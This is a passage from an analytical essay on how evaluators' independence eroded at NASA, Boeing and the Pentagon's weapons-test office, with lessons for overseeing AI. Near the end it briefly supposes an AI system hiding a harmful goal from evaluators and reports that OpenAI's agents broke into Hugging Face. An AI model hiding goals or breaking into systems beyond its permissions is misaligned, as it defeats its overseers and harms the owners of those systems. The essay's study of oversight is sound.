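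The complaint about delay has some support from people with no stake in the cuts. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reports that in December 2025 GAO partly blamed problems with testing for the slow development of weapons. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, former defence officials said the cuts could get weapons to troops faster but might remove essential independent oversight. GAO also found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes.

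But GAO recommended dealing with delay by involving testers earlier, when designs are easier to change. That will be difficult for an office with nearly three times as much work per person. Congress has since required the defence secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's legal duties. Senator Warren and her colleagues argued in August 2026 that the Pentagon was not meeting this requirement and had never justified the cuts.

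### Testing the Pentagon's AI

GAO made no separate finding about how the cuts affected tests of AI-enabled weapons. The cuts could matter a good deal for these tests, because the American military already uses AI in war. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, through a platform made by Palantir, during Operation Epic Fury. The test office would normally oversee a major weapon that relied on AI, but might not see one that a service developed on the faster route.

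The office responsible for the Pentagon's AI more generally is less independent. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) explains that the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer has the main responsibility both for developing and deploying AI and for overseeing its responsible use. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 prioritises speed. According to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026), the Pentagon had 378 reported uses of AI by February, but the office that oversees responsible use had filled only three of its 10 posts, which left it weak even without cuts.

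### How independence erodes

The evaluators in these cases had quite different rights, but someone who wanted the product to go ahead controlled their money, their careers or the size of their staff.

| Decision right | NASA safety staff before 2003 | Boeing unit members | Pentagon test office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | Mostly the programmes they checked | Boeing | Defence secretary requests it, Congress grants it |
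| Staffing and appraisal | Field centres, which depended on programme money | Boeing managers | Defence secretary can cut posts |
| Access | Relied heavily on the programme's own analysis | Good, because they work at the company | Legal right to records, harder to use after the cuts |
| Reporting | The programme and NASA headquarters | Boeing and the FAA | Defence secretary and Congress |
| Release | Headquarters office signed the flight certificate | Can withhold an approval | No veto, but must report before full production |

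In all three cases the evaluators kept their formal duties as their position weakened, so an outsider who read only the rules would have missed most of the damage. Someone at the broadband company could weaken its evaluation unit in the same way by leaving two posts unfilled for a year. The unit would keep its place on the organisation chart and its right to object, but it would read fewer conversations and so find fewer problems.

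Independence eroded at very different speeds. At NASA it took years, and many of the people who contributed probably thought they were making reasonable savings. At Boeing, members of the unit faced pressure individually, through their raises and assignments. At the Pentagon, the test office lost most of its staff through a single memo.

The Pentagon's case also shows a weakness in using law to protect evaluators. The law preserved the office and its duties, whereas a company can quickly abolish an evaluation unit. But the law did not set a staffing level, so Hegseth could describe anything it did not specifically require as unnecessary and keep only enough staff to do the legal minimum.

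Organisations usually restored their evaluators' independence after a disaster. NASA strengthened its safety organisation after the Apollo fire, Challenger and Columbia, and Boeing reorganised after the MAX crashes. Evaluators are most likely to lose money and staff after a long run without accidents, when their work seems least necessary. Bank supervisors relaxed their guidance on model validation in 2026, long after the financial crisis, though they gave other reasons.

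### Why AI may be harder

Spaceflight, aviation and weapons testing had engineering standards that most experts accepted. After foam hit the space shuttle Columbia, engineers used a computer model to estimate the damage, but the foam was about 400 times larger than the objects the model was designed for. A safety officer with enough authority could have cited that number and demanded pictures of the damage. An evaluator who suspects that an AI system is hiding a harmful goal has no evidence that clear, so a manager can more easily dismiss her concern as a difference of opinion.

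Accident records also help evaluators. When an airliner crashes, investigators can usually establish the cause, which gives safety staff a strong argument for more money or authority. Harm from AI may be spread over millions of conversations, with no single event to investigate. But some AI failures are as visible as a crash. OpenAI tightened its controls after its agents broke into Hugging Face, much as NASA did after its accidents.

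A legislature can also investigate when government evaluators lose staff, and can order an agency to fund them. An AI company's evaluators mostly depend on the company's directors, unless a law protects them.

These three cases can't show how often independence fails. Investigators studied NASA and Boeing because people had died, and GAO studied the Pentagon's test office because Congress was worried about the cuts. An evaluation unit that kept its budget and influence for 30 years would be much less likely to attract an investigation.
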